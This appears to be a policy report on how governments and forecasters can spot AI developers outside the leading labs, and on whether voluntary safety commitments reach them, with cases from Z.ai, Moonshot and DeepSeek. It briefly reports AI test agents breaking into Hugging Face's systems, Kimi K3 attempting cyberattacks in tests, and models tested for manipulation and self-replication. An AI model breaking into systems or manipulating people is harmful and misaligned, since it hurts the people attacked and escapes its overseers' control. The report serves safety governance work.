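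Tracking hiring would have helped forecasters spot Xiaomi, because Luo Fuli, who leads its AI model team, had worked on R1 at DeepSeek. It would have helped less with DeepSeek, which recruited mostly new graduates. Tracking funding would have worked well for Moonshot but would have missed DeepSeek, which took no outside money until 17 months after R1.

According to Remler, China's internet regulator keeps a central registry of all AI products offered to the public. Developers must submit documentation and pass a security assessment before they launch. Chinese officials should therefore know about a new chatbot before its foreign competitors do, but they would not find a trading firm's private model in the registry.

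Test scores are available only after a model has been built, but forecasters can use them without a theory about which kinds of organization can build strong AI. The scores can also be an early sign of a developer's next model, as those of DeepSeek's November 2024 preview were.

A practical rule might be to add an organization to the watchlist when it shows two different kinds of signs. DeepSeek would have qualified by February 2024, because its parent had chips and DeepSeek had published its own papers. Buying chips would not be enough on its own.

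### What existing trackers cover

Epoch AI's database has the widest coverage, with 3,731 models, of which 1,128 count as notable. To find models above 10²⁵ operations, Epoch AI first reviewed every recent release from seven companies with enough hardware, including Nvidia and ByteDance. It then searched for unfamiliar developers on test leaderboards, including two that focus on Chinese models, and among the most-downloaded large models on the sharing site Hugging Face. It treated any model that scored at least as well as the weakest one known to exceed 10²⁵ operations as a candidate.

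When a developer did not disclose enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch estimated it from test scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method overestimates how much compute efficient developers use. For DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ operations, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. This error is serious for a compute database but fairly harmless for a watchlist, because it draws attention to developers that are doing unusually well.

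Speed is a bigger problem. Epoch aims to add the most prominent models within days, but lesser-known ones can take months, so the delay is likely to be longest for developers that few people are watching.

Government institutes choose far fewer models. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* concentrates on the frontier models that people are most likely to use where the stakes are high, and adds open-source models "where relevant". AISI picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro for its comparison of open and closed models because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber skills when it came out. This criterion is a good one because it would apply equally to a model from a university, but AISI can only apply it to models it already knows are strong.

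CAISI's published assessments of outside developers have concentrated on Chinese models. Remler found that CAISI's parent, the US Commerce Department, had published only three of them by June 2026, weeks or months after the models' release. Remler wants the department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of each release and a report on China's AI developers twice a year.

CAISI has since become faster. It published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after release, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI seven days after release. But the two bodies could run so few tests on K3 before its weights were public that their estimate of its cyber capability had a wider margin of error than those for other models. A 72-hour report would usually have to be a first estimate, unless the developer gave testers access before launch.

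Concordia AI, an AI safety organization in Beijing, runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. Concordia AI's *10 key insights*, published when the platform launched in 2025, says it tracks 15 leading developers from several countries, including OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of human control, and scores each model for capability and safety.

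Applying the same tests to every developer revealed some results that a ranking by capability would have hidden. For instance, Tencent's Hunyuan models had risen steeply in biological risk, and xAI's Grok had risen steeply in loss-of-control risk. But the announcement gives no rule for adding a sixteenth developer. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter says the organization launched a second version of the platform in July 2026, and reported in August that risk scores had risen severalfold.

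All four trackers can cover a model only after somebody notices it. Epoch has the best method for finding unfamiliar developers and the institutes have the best tests, so an institute could use Epoch's search to decide what to test next, with little extra work for either.

### What testers learned from anonymous models

Developers sometimes put an unreleased model on OpenRouter anonymously to get honest feedback. These launches are a natural experiment in how much outsiders can learn about a model without knowing who made it.

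Hunter Alpha appeared on March 11, 2026. Its profile advertised a trillion parameters and a context window of a million tokens, which matched rumors about DeepSeek's V4. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* reports that the model also gave the same training cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot, May 2025. The AI engineer Daniel Dewhurst thought its reasoning style was probably the strongest clue, because that is hard to disguise. But Umur Ozkul, who runs independent benchmark tests, found that the model handled tokens differently from DeepSeek's and concluded that it was probably not V4.

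Ozkul was right. On March 18 Xiaomi's team said that Hunter Alpha was an early test version of its MiMo-V2-Pro, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4 is revealed*. Luo had come from DeepSeek, which may explain the similar reasoning style. Five months after Xiaomi's statement, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still wrongly described Hunter Alpha as DeepSeek V4's debut.

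The next mystery went better. Ox Alpha appeared on August 20, and a day later the independent researcher Ben Davis was "99 percent" sure that it came from Z.ai. 李, in *神秘AI模型编程测试超越GPT-5.6和Claude，技术特征指向智谱未发布新模型*, describes the evidence:

1. Davis sent 25 different prompts to Ox Alpha and to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and compared how many tokens each service counted. Developers divide text into tokens in different ways, so the counts usually differ. These differed by exactly 75 every time, presumably because the service added a hidden instruction to each prompt.
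2. He sent four test videos to Ox Alpha and to an earlier Z.ai model that accepts video. Both counted the same number of tokens, about 147 per second of video, while models from Xiaomi and Alibaba followed other patterns.
3. Ox Alpha refused audio, as Z.ai's earlier model did. Xiaomi's accepted it.

Others found error messages that pointed to Z.ai's servers, according to the AI company TinyFish. Late in the search, testers noticed that Ox Alpha seemed to use a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) from OpenAI, and some wrongly suspected Microsoft. But OpenAI has published that tokenizer, so any developer can build on it. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that on August 26 Z.ai confirmed Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash.

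Testers had more trouble measuring how good Ox Alpha was. It solved eight of ten programming tasks in one early test, while Claude Fable 5 scored 65 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 62 percent. Ten tasks are too few for such a comparison, because a model with GLM-5.3's success rate would solve at least eight about 20 percent of the time. On another test, Ox Alpha scored slightly below GLM-5.3.

Token usage was no better a measure. Ox Alpha processed 23.2 trillion tokens in a week, twice as many as its nearest competitor on OpenRouter, but it was free. Yicai Global points out that token counts do not show the number of users or successful tasks.

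Some facts had to come from the developer. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* could give the model's parameter count (320 billion, 18 billion of them active) only after Z.ai announced the model. The design combines Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention with compressed and sparse attention from DeepSeek, so even someone who had seen it could have attributed the model to the wrong company. Z.ai also said that it had served every request with Chinese-made chips, but did not say which ones. An observer who tracked only Nvidia's sales would have missed those chips.

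The methods that worked for Ox Alpha all compared it with models from known developers. They would work much less well on an organization's first model, which is the case a wider watchlist most needs to catch. If a newcomer had built on an open model from Alibaba, the token counts would probably have wrongly suggested that Alibaba was the developer.

Safety bodies can wait a few days to learn who developed a model. A list based on criteria could have included "Hunter Alpha, developer unknown" on March 11, while a list of developers' names could not have covered the model until March 18. Safety institutes could test such models immediately, but they should not use private test questions. Hunter Alpha's provider logged all prompts and answers and reserved the right to use them to improve the model, so an institute that sent private questions would have revealed them to an unknown developer.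 An institute should instead use public questions or write new ones that it doesn't need to keep private.

### How often should forecasters expect a surprise?

Suppose that 200 organizations outside the usual lists have the means to build a strong model, and that each has a 1 percent chance of a capability surprise in a given year. Both numbers are only illustrative. The expected number of surprises is 200 × 0.01, or two a year. If the organizations succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one is

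1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

A forecaster could therefore be right to dismiss each of the 200 individually but wrong to expect a year without surprises. This is the main argument for including an "any other organization" category and giving it a substantial probability, even when no single candidate stands out.

One event can help many organizations at once, so their chances are not independent. MBZUAI and the s1 researchers built on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Harvey built on Kimi K3. Suppose a much stronger open base model appears in one year out of ten and raises every organization's chances that year. The table keeps the long-run average at two surprises a year and changes only how they cluster.

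| Assumption | Yearly chance for each organization | Expected surprises in a year with a new base model | Chance of at least one surprise in any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% every year | 2 | 87% |
| Some clustering | 0.5%, or 5.5% with a new base model | 11 | 67% |
| Strong clustering | 0.1%, or 9.1% with a new base model | 18 | 26% |

With strong clustering, no surprise models appear in three years out of four, and 18 appear in the other. Past frequency is then a poor guide. During the quiet years, observers may conclude that they are watching the right companies, and a safety institute that had hired enough testers for the average year would be overwhelmed when the 18 models arrived. It is easier to watch for the shared cause, the release of a much stronger open base model, than to watch all 200 organizations. After each such release, forecasters should raise their estimates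 for everyone who could use the model.

A wider watchlist also produces more false alarms, because on average only two of the same 200 organizations will cause a surprise. The next table compares three possible rules for choosing which organizations to examine.

| Rule | Share of surprises it catches | Share of the others it flags | Surprises caught per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
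| Strict | 50% | 2% | 1.0 | 4 |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 1.6 | 20 |
| Loose | 95% | 30% | 1.9 | 59 |

Moving from the strict rule to the moderate one adds about 26 false alarms for each additional surprise caught, and moving from moderate to loose adds about 132. Investigating 26 false alarms seems worthwhile for early notice of another DeepSeek if each check takes an afternoon of reading an organization's papers, but not if it takes weeks of laboratory testing.

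An institute can avoid much of this problem by checking in two stages. Suppose it applies the moderate rule and then gives each flagged organization's latest model a short test, which 90 percent of the real cases and 10 percent of the false alarms pass. It would need to run only three or four full evaluations a year, and about 42 percent of them would involve a real surprise. It would still miss more than a quarter of the surprises, some because the organization had released nothing to test.

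### More models than testers can handle

Testers who choose models by training compute would face a rapidly growing workload. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass two thresholds that governments have used, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, that 30 to 40 percent of it would go to training released models, and that this share would be split among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

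The forecast for the end of 2028, with 90 percent confidence, is between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and between 45 and 148 trained with more than 10²⁶. The table gives the median forecasts. The number of new models above 10²⁵ in each year is that year's total minus the previous year's.

| Year | Total above 10²⁵ | New that year | Total above 10²⁶ | New models within tenfold of the largest |
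|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 22 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 77 | 32 | 24 | 15 |
| 2027 | 117 | 40 | 47 | 16 |
| 2028 | 165 | 48 | 81 | 15 |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result by another method. It forecast about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate data. When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual numbers all fell within its 90 percent ranges, but the method had been fitted to data from those years.

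CAISI took 22 days to publish its assessment of GLM-5.2. At that pace, a team working on one model at a time could assess about 17 a year. That would be enough to cover the models trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute, but covering every new model above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would take three such teams. The comparison is crude because 22 calendar days are not the same as 22 days of work, and one team can test several models at once.

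A relative limit, such as "within tenfold of the largest", would keep the work manageable, but it would have excluded DeepSeek-V3. Kumar and Manning take GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as the largest model of 2024. V3 used 8.7 percent of that, just short of the 10 percent needed. It seems well worth widening the limit to about 32-fold, which would have included V3 and raised the expected number of models to between 20 and 24 a year.

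Neither forecast counts post-trained versions separately. Epoch AI treats V3 and R1 as one model, for example. By the same rule, GLM-5.3 would not count as new, though it doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench. Compute-based counts can help an institute decide how many testers to hire, but the institute also needs to retest models after further training.

### Preparing for a capability, whoever has it

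Even a very good watchlist will miss some developers. A government can reduce the damage by preparing for a dangerous capability as soon as any model has it, without waiting to learn whether Google, a hedge fund or a university will build the next one. For instance, once one model can write working attacks on an up-to-date browser, the government might require hospitals and power companies to install security updates faster.

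Remler makes a related argument about China, that judging models by their rank encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. Remler argues that a model that can run a cyberattack by itself is dangerous whether or not an American model is better. Remler applies this only to Chinese developers and attributes most of the risk to the Chinese state, but the point about capability holds for developers anywhere.

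Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. UK AISI estimates the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills, so when a closed model gains a new cyber skill, an open-weight model will probably have it within a year. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organizations to strengthen their basic defenses and to use AI in them.

Preparing for capabilities works only if outside developers follow the leading labs. General-purpose developers have done so so far, but in biology, groups such as the Arc Institute may be the leaders, with no earlier closed model to provide warning. Preparation is also harder in biology, because developing a new vaccine takes far longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can do in days. A government that wants a developer to delay publishing its weights also still has to know which developer to contact.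 Preparing for capabilities therefore reduces the harm from missing an organization, but biology in particular still needs a watchlist.

### What broad monitoring would cost

The earliest signs are also the most intrusive to collect. To learn who is renting thousands of chips, a government would have to ask cloud companies about their customers, most of whom have nothing to do with frontier AI. Tracking hiring means monitoring individual researchers, and a list of those who have changed employers could easily be used for other purposes, especially between rival countries.

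Some of this information could stay private. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* describes a system, announced by OpenAI in August 2026, that looks for misuse across a customer's requests while the customer keeps the encryption keys. OpenAI's staff receive only a narrow signal about the type of activity. Similarly, a cloud company might tell a safety institute that an unnamed customer had passed a training compute threshold, and name the customer only if the institute could justify the request. Nobody seems to have tried this for watchlists, and a customer could still avoid notice by dividing its work among several providers.

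Monitoring could also discourage the openness it depends on. If publishing a paper or a model's weights brings official attention, some developers will stop publishing, and observers will lose the best free evidence they have. Fewer published weights would also hinder safety research. AISI notes that some of this research, including its own, requires access to a model's weights.

The moderate rule above would put 20 organizations a year on the list unnecessarily. They may never know if an analyst only reads their papers, but questionnaires, audits or nervous investors would hurt a laboratory of ten people far more than they would hurt Google. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either lighten the requirements for less risky models or exclude some models altogether.

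A list that used only public information and carried no obligations would avoid most of these drawbacks. It would have identified DeepSeek from its papers and its founder's interviews, but would probably miss a trading firm that rented its chips quietly and published nothing.

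## Do voluntary safety commitments reach these developers?

Finding a developer early helps only if someone can influence what it does. Governments have relied mainly on voluntary commitments, in which a company promises to test its models for severe risks and to hold back any that are too dangerous. Such a commitment takes four steps to affect a model: someone asks the developer to commit, the developer signs, it publishes specific rules, and it acts on them when a model reaches a limit. Outside developers have dropped out at every step, though some have acted without taking the earlier ones.

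### Twenty signatures from Seoul

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies promised to decide in advance which risks from a model would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework describing how they would test for those risks and respond. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limit they had set. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

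Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments in Seoul and four joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The table shows what the twenty had published by late 2025, as listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatories | Published a safety framework | Published something narrower | Published neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading labs | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | – | – |
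| Others | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia | IBM, Samsung | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu (Z.ai) |

All five leading labs had published a framework, but only seven of the other fifteen signatories had, and three of those seven are among the largest companies in the world. Those that had not included Z.ai, Mistral and the Abu Dhabi institute behind the Falcon models. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence until June 3, 2026, still found no full framework at Z.ai or Mistral, which were by then almost 16 months late.

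Five of the six publish open-weight models, and the usual framework does not suit such companies well. METR found that eleven of the twelve published frameworks include measures to protect a model's weights from theft, but these matter little to a developer that gives its weights to everyone. Such a developer needs strict rules for deciding whether to publish, because it cannot withdraw the weights afterwards. But Meta and Nvidia had both released open-weight models and still wrote frameworks.

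Many outside developers never signed the commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organizers approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed there. MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese startup, joined later. Singer does not name the invited companies that did not sign, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek or Moonshot received an invitation. No university or trading firm signed.

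### China's own commitments

In December 2024, a month before R1's release, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them. According to Singer, sixteen of the seventeen had not made such commitments before, which implies that Zhipu signed both sets.

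The two texts have a lot in common, and some of the wording is identical. Under both, companies are to attack their own models to find severe threats, be open about what the models can and cannot do, and put people in charge of safety. The Chinese text has more on the security of data and critical infrastructure. It also has a line on safety measures for open-source releases, which matter more to companies like DeepSeek than protection against theft.

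The Seoul text focuses on red lines, meaning limits that a model must not cross and steps to take if it does. The Chinese text emphasizes them much less. Without a red line, a company can test a model thoroughly, find that it is dangerous, report the result and still release the model without breaking its commitments. Singer suggests that the Chinese government may have considered red lines too restrictive while it was trying to show support for the AI industry.

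The Chinese commitments may still carry more weight with the companies that signed them, because the industry ministry guides the alliance that led the effort. In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups produced recommendations and a self-discipline pledge, which Singer says became the basis of binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company therefore has reason to treat a voluntary pledge as early notice of regulation. DeepSeek's earlier promise still stands, but its absence from a later round of the commitments suggests that even this kind of pledge does not keep every important developer participating.

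### What a published framework is worth

A good framework consists largely of if-then rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe how the parts should fit together:

1. The company states how much risk it will accept, ideally as a probability and a severity of harm.
2. It chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a hacking test.
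3. It sets the level of protection it must reach once a model passes that score.
4. If it cannot reach that level, it stops developing or releasing the model until it can.

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve greatly by copying ideas from competitors' frameworks.

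The frameworks were weakest at the first step. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". Most also scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. For important decisions, such as whether to pause development, the frameworks often used phrases like "may consider". The scores measure what companies commit to on paper, so a company may do more or less than its framework requires.

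An outside developer's framework can be as complete as a leading lab's. METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine common elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting a release. G42's contains all nine, as do those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. xAI's has six, Naver's and Nvidia's have five, and Cohere's has four. G42 promises stronger safeguards for a model that could, for example, help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a biological weapon. But its framework covers only biological and cyber threats, and it does not automatically bind MBZUAI, G42's partner on K2 Think, which did not sign the Seoul commitments.

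The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough check of whether signing and publishing are associated with better safety practice. A panel of seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

| Company | Signed in Seoul | Published a framework | Grade for framework | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− | 2.66 |
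| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F | 0.33 |

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed overall. Among the four companies without a framework, the two that had signed in Seoul averaged 0.61 and the two that had not averaged 0.67, so a signature alone made no visible difference. Companies that had published a framework mostly scored higher, partly because the framework itself counts toward the total. xAI is the exception. It had a framework but scored below two Chinese companies that had none.

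Nine companies are too few for firm conclusions, and the grades reflect the institute's strong interest in extreme risks. Mistral, for instance, was marked down because its leaders play down those risks. The panel also attributed the Chinese companies' ratings largely to Chinese regulation and gave the companies little credit for their own initiatives.

### Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3

Z.ai had no published safety framework when GLM-5.3 proved better at hacking than the company had expected, but it delayed releasing the weights. It announced the model on August 14, 2026, and gave selected security partners access in controlled settings. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, Z.ai said it would spend two weeks testing and strengthening the model's safety and security controls. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* reports that the weights appeared on August 28.

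According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. The article also lists three protections that Z.ai had added: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks.

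Only the third of these necessarily comes with the weights, and further training can weaken it. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or changed the model after release. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, later judged the released model's safeguards weak.

Z.ai did not publish enough for outsiders to tell what the two-week delay achieved. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives scores on three hacking benchmarks but no results for the safeguards. Z.ai could have let a safety institute test the August 14 and August 28 versions of the model with the same malicious requests. If both versions had complied equally often, the delay would have improved the safeguards very little.

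The two-week delay may also have given defenders time to repair flaws. At launch, Z.ai offered OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to search code for flaws, and offered scans to maintainers of open-source software. It said its models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Two weeks is long enough to repair some of these but probably too short for every hospital or factory to install the repairs.

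*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary hold with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organizations register before using their most capable hacking models. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with strong hacking skills would probably make cyber threats grow much faster. OpenAI had a commercial interest in that argument, but it had also just seen its own test agents break into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

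Hugging Face's response to the breach supports the opposite case. The company investigated with Z.ai's older GLM-5.2 because safeguards had prevented American models from helping. For a defender in that position, an open model with few restrictions was more useful than a stronger model that refused.

A framework would have made the August decision easier to judge. For example, Z.ai could have promised beforehand that if a model scored above 40 percent on ExploitBench, it would keep the weights private until outside testers bypassed the safeguards in fewer than one in ten attempts. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, so the rule would have applied. Without such a rule, Z.ai chose the length of the delay and the conditions for ending it after seeing the results.

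### Moonshot leaves hacking out of the training data

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the July tests. For K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried to make the model itself less capable of them. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, but kept general programming, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

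This approach, which the Arc Institute also used for Evo 2, suits open weights better than screening requests does.

Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with a similar version that it had trained without the restrictions. On its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the restricted version scored 81.0 percent and the unrestricted one 90.5 percent. The restricted version therefore failed twice as often, on 19 percent of the test instead of 9.5. That is a real reduction, but a patient attacker might make up for it by trying again. If repeated attempts were independent, two tries would succeed

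1 − 0.19² ≈ 96 percent of the time.

In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, so a second try would help less. Even with the restrictions, K3.1 Pro did better on the test than its predecessor.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If "absolute" includes closed models, Moonshot could meet this aim and still release a model much more capable than existing open ones. In Z.ai's comparison on ExploitBench, the best closed model scored 78 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent. An open-weight model that scored 70 percent would not extend the absolute frontier, but it would give everyone a far better hacking tool than they could download before. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem in several published frameworks, which measure a model's risk against competitors' models. If every company does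 this, their standards can all fall together.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on November 5 that the weights were out, close to the date Moonshot had promised.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, had not signed the Seoul commitments, but in July 2025 it released the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework sets two limits for each kind of risk, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its release, its development or both.

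The laboratory also tested models against these lines in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and self-replication. None crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed it for biology and chemistry. None crossed the yellow line for hacking, but that result was out of date a year later, when GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits.

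The framework has the if-then structure that the Chinese industry commitments mostly lack. But the laboratory is a research institute, and its framework does not bind Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai.

### Four steps, developer by developer

The table brings the main outside developers together. "Unclear" in the first column means there is no public record of an invitation.

| Developer | Asked | Signed | Published a framework | Acted on a severe risk |
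|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Seoul and Chinese commitments | No | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights |
| DeepSeek | Yes, in China | Chinese commitments, but not the later round | No | None known |
| Moonshot | Unclear | Not Seoul | None known | Removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | Yes | Seoul | Not by late 2025 | None known |
| Mistral | Yes | Seoul | No | None known |
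| G42 | Yes | Seoul | Yes | None known |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Yes | Seoul | Not by late 2025 | None known |
| MBZUAI | Unclear | Not Seoul | None known | Published safety tests, including poor results |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unclear | Not Seoul | Yes | Tested models against its own limits |
| Arc Institute | Unclear | Not Seoul | None known | Left some viruses out of Evo 2's training data |
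| Ubiquant, Sakana AI, Apertus project | Unclear | Not Seoul | None known | None known |

Neither of the two companies that held something back in 2026 had published a safety framework, and Moonshot had not signed the Seoul commitments. A safety body that judged developers by their signatures would have trusted Mistral, which had signed, more than Moonshot. It would do better to record what each developer does when a model turns out to be dangerous, although most of these developers may not have faced that situation yet.

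### Safety, commerce or government pressure?

Z.ai and Moonshot both gave safety as their reason. Z.ai gave up two weeks in a fast-moving market, and Moonshot released a model that was worse at one task than it could have been. These sacrifices were small, so they are only modest evidence of how much either company would give up for safety. Z.ai did answer the Future of Life Institute's detailed survey, which DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI did not.

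After visiting the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with rules. Chinese regulators have concentrated more on politically sensitive content than on weapons or loss of control. Several people at the conference argued that the chip shortage leaves labs with too little computing power for safety tests. They had an interest in saying so because they want the United States to relax its export controls, but the shortage is real.

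Commercial motives best explain why these companies publish weights. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* points out that open releases bring Chinese startups attention, investors and recruits. They also let other people run the models on their own computers, which helps companies that don't have enough chips to serve every user themselves. Graylin and colleagues add that text models earn little in China, so the labs increasingly depend on foreign customers. A reputation for supplying hackers would put off some of those customers.

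Z.ai's delay had commercial advantages too. Until the weights were public, nobody could run GLM-5.3 without paying Z.ai for a subscription or direct access. The company's warning that the model was unusually good at finding flaws also served as advertising for its new security service. This doesn't show that the concern was insincere, because the same decision could serve both purposes.

The evidence for government pressure rests mostly on timing. In July, China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited by CNAS (2026). The most restrictive option was a ban on public release. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 the following month. But lab leaders at the Shanghai conference told Graylin that they had felt no pressure to close their models. Graylin offers three possible explanations: the labs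 did not yet know of the plans, officials disagreed among themselves, or the plans were narrower than a general move away from open weights.

The timing is even closer for Moonshot, which announced its limits about a week after China proposed export controls on AI tools for producing malware and finding software flaws. The proposal came too late to have caused the limits, because Moonshot must have filtered its data before it trained the model, but the company could have known or guessed that the controls were coming. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may introduce different rules for different levels of risk, and Lawfare predicts that regulators will restrict releases of very capable models once hackers use them in ways that embarrass the Communist Party.

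Commerce probably explains the openness, and some mixture of real concern and expected regulation explains the limits. Biology offers a way to tell concern from expected regulation, because Graylin found that Chinese regulators pay comparatively little attention to biological and chemical misuse. A company that also restricted its models there, without a rule to prompt it, would be doing more than complying. The motive also affects how far the practice will spread, because expected Chinese regulation could lead other Chinese developers to adopt it but would not influence Mistral or an institute in Abu Dhabi in the same way.

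### Would a pact among the leading labs only help the others?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must improve frontier models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction. Amodei and Altman also committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees.

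All four men run leading labs or the companies that own them. The obvious objection to a pact is that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and any newcomer would be free to carry on, so the most closely watched companies would lose their lead to developers that have promised less.

Simple arithmetic shows how quickly that could happen. Suppose the outside developers are L months behind and the leading labs slow to a fraction s of their former pace. If the outsiders keep to their old pace, they catch up after

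t = L ÷ (1 − s) months.

If the lag is six months and the leading labs move at half speed, that takes a year. With UK AISI's lag of four to seven months for cyber skills, it takes eight to 14 months.

But outside developers partly depend on the leading labs. They learn from their published ideas and sometimes train on their models' answers, so they too would slow down if the frontier did. Let a be the share of the outsiders' progress that they would make without this help. The gap then closes more slowly:

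t = L ÷ (a × (1 − s))

The table applies this to a lag of six months. The values of a are only illustrative.

| Pace of the leading labs | Outsiders fully independent (a = 1) | Half independent (a = 0.5) | Mostly dependent (a = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent of normal | 30 months | 60 months | 150 months |
| 50 percent | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months |
| Complete pause | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months |

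Nobody knows the value of *a*. K2-Horizon owed much of its skill to demonstrations from other companies' models, which suggests that *a* is low for some developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot have produced inventions of their own, which suggests that it is higher for the strongest. The objection is therefore serious against a long pause but much weaker against a slight or temporary slowdown, because labs with a six-month lead could use part of it for safety work and still be ahead.

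The formula also applies only to catching up. An outsider that caught up would have no stronger model to copy from and would have to make the next advance itself, probably with less computing power. Some could do it, but the speed at which they caught up would be a poor guide to how fast they would then advance.

One reply is to bring the outsiders into the agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI set this condition when they endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, a pause would take effect only if several companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms that each could verify. That would answer the objection, but it lets any large developer prevent a pause by refusing. Amodei considers the more ambitious kinds of global agreement unlikely. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted inspection before, as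 in 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union opened missile sites to each other's inspectors.

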